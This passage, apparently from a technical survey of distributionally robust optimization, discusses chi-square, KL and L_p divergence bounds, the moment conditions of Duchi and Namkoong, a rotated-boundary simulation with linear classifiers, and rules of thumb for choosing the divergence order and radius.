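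As the radius σ shrinks to zero, the chi-square upper bound tends to 1/(1 − γ) times the ordinary rate, when it should tend to the ordinary rate itself. Wang, Bastian and colleagues list a sharper chi-square bound that does so, the ordinary rate times 1 + max{σ, √σ}/(1 − γ). Its √σ/(1 − γ) term has the same form as the extra term in their own KL bound. They also list a result for L_p balls with the same rate as for total variation, and warn that results for one kind of ball may not carry over to another.

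### Choosing the kind of ball

The order k also determines which costs have a finite robust cost. Duchi and Namkoong point out that a finite moment of order k/(k − 1) is enough at order k, whereas KL requires exponential moments. The earlier example of a cost that exceeds R with probability 1/R² has an infinite robust cost under KL and chi-square, but a finite one at any order above 2.

A lower order gives more protection but slows learning. Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on 100 simulated records with 10% of the labels flipped, using a radius of 0.5 and orders of 1.5, 2 and 4. They then tested the classifiers on data with the true boundary between the labels rotated by varying angles. With no rotation, ordinary training had the lowest average loss and order 1.5 the highest. With large rotations, the ranking reversed.

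They regard the choice of divergence as an open problem and suggest two rules of thumb. One is to sort the training data by the quantity being predicted, cut it into five groups, hold out a fifth of each group, and keep the order and radius with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The other is to tune both settings on a small sample from a population known to be harder than average, if the decision maker has one. In their simulations, both rules protected the worst-off groups but moderately reduced average performance, and tuning on the harder sample worked well even for groups far from the one sampled. Neither rule guarantees protection against distributions outside the ball it selects.
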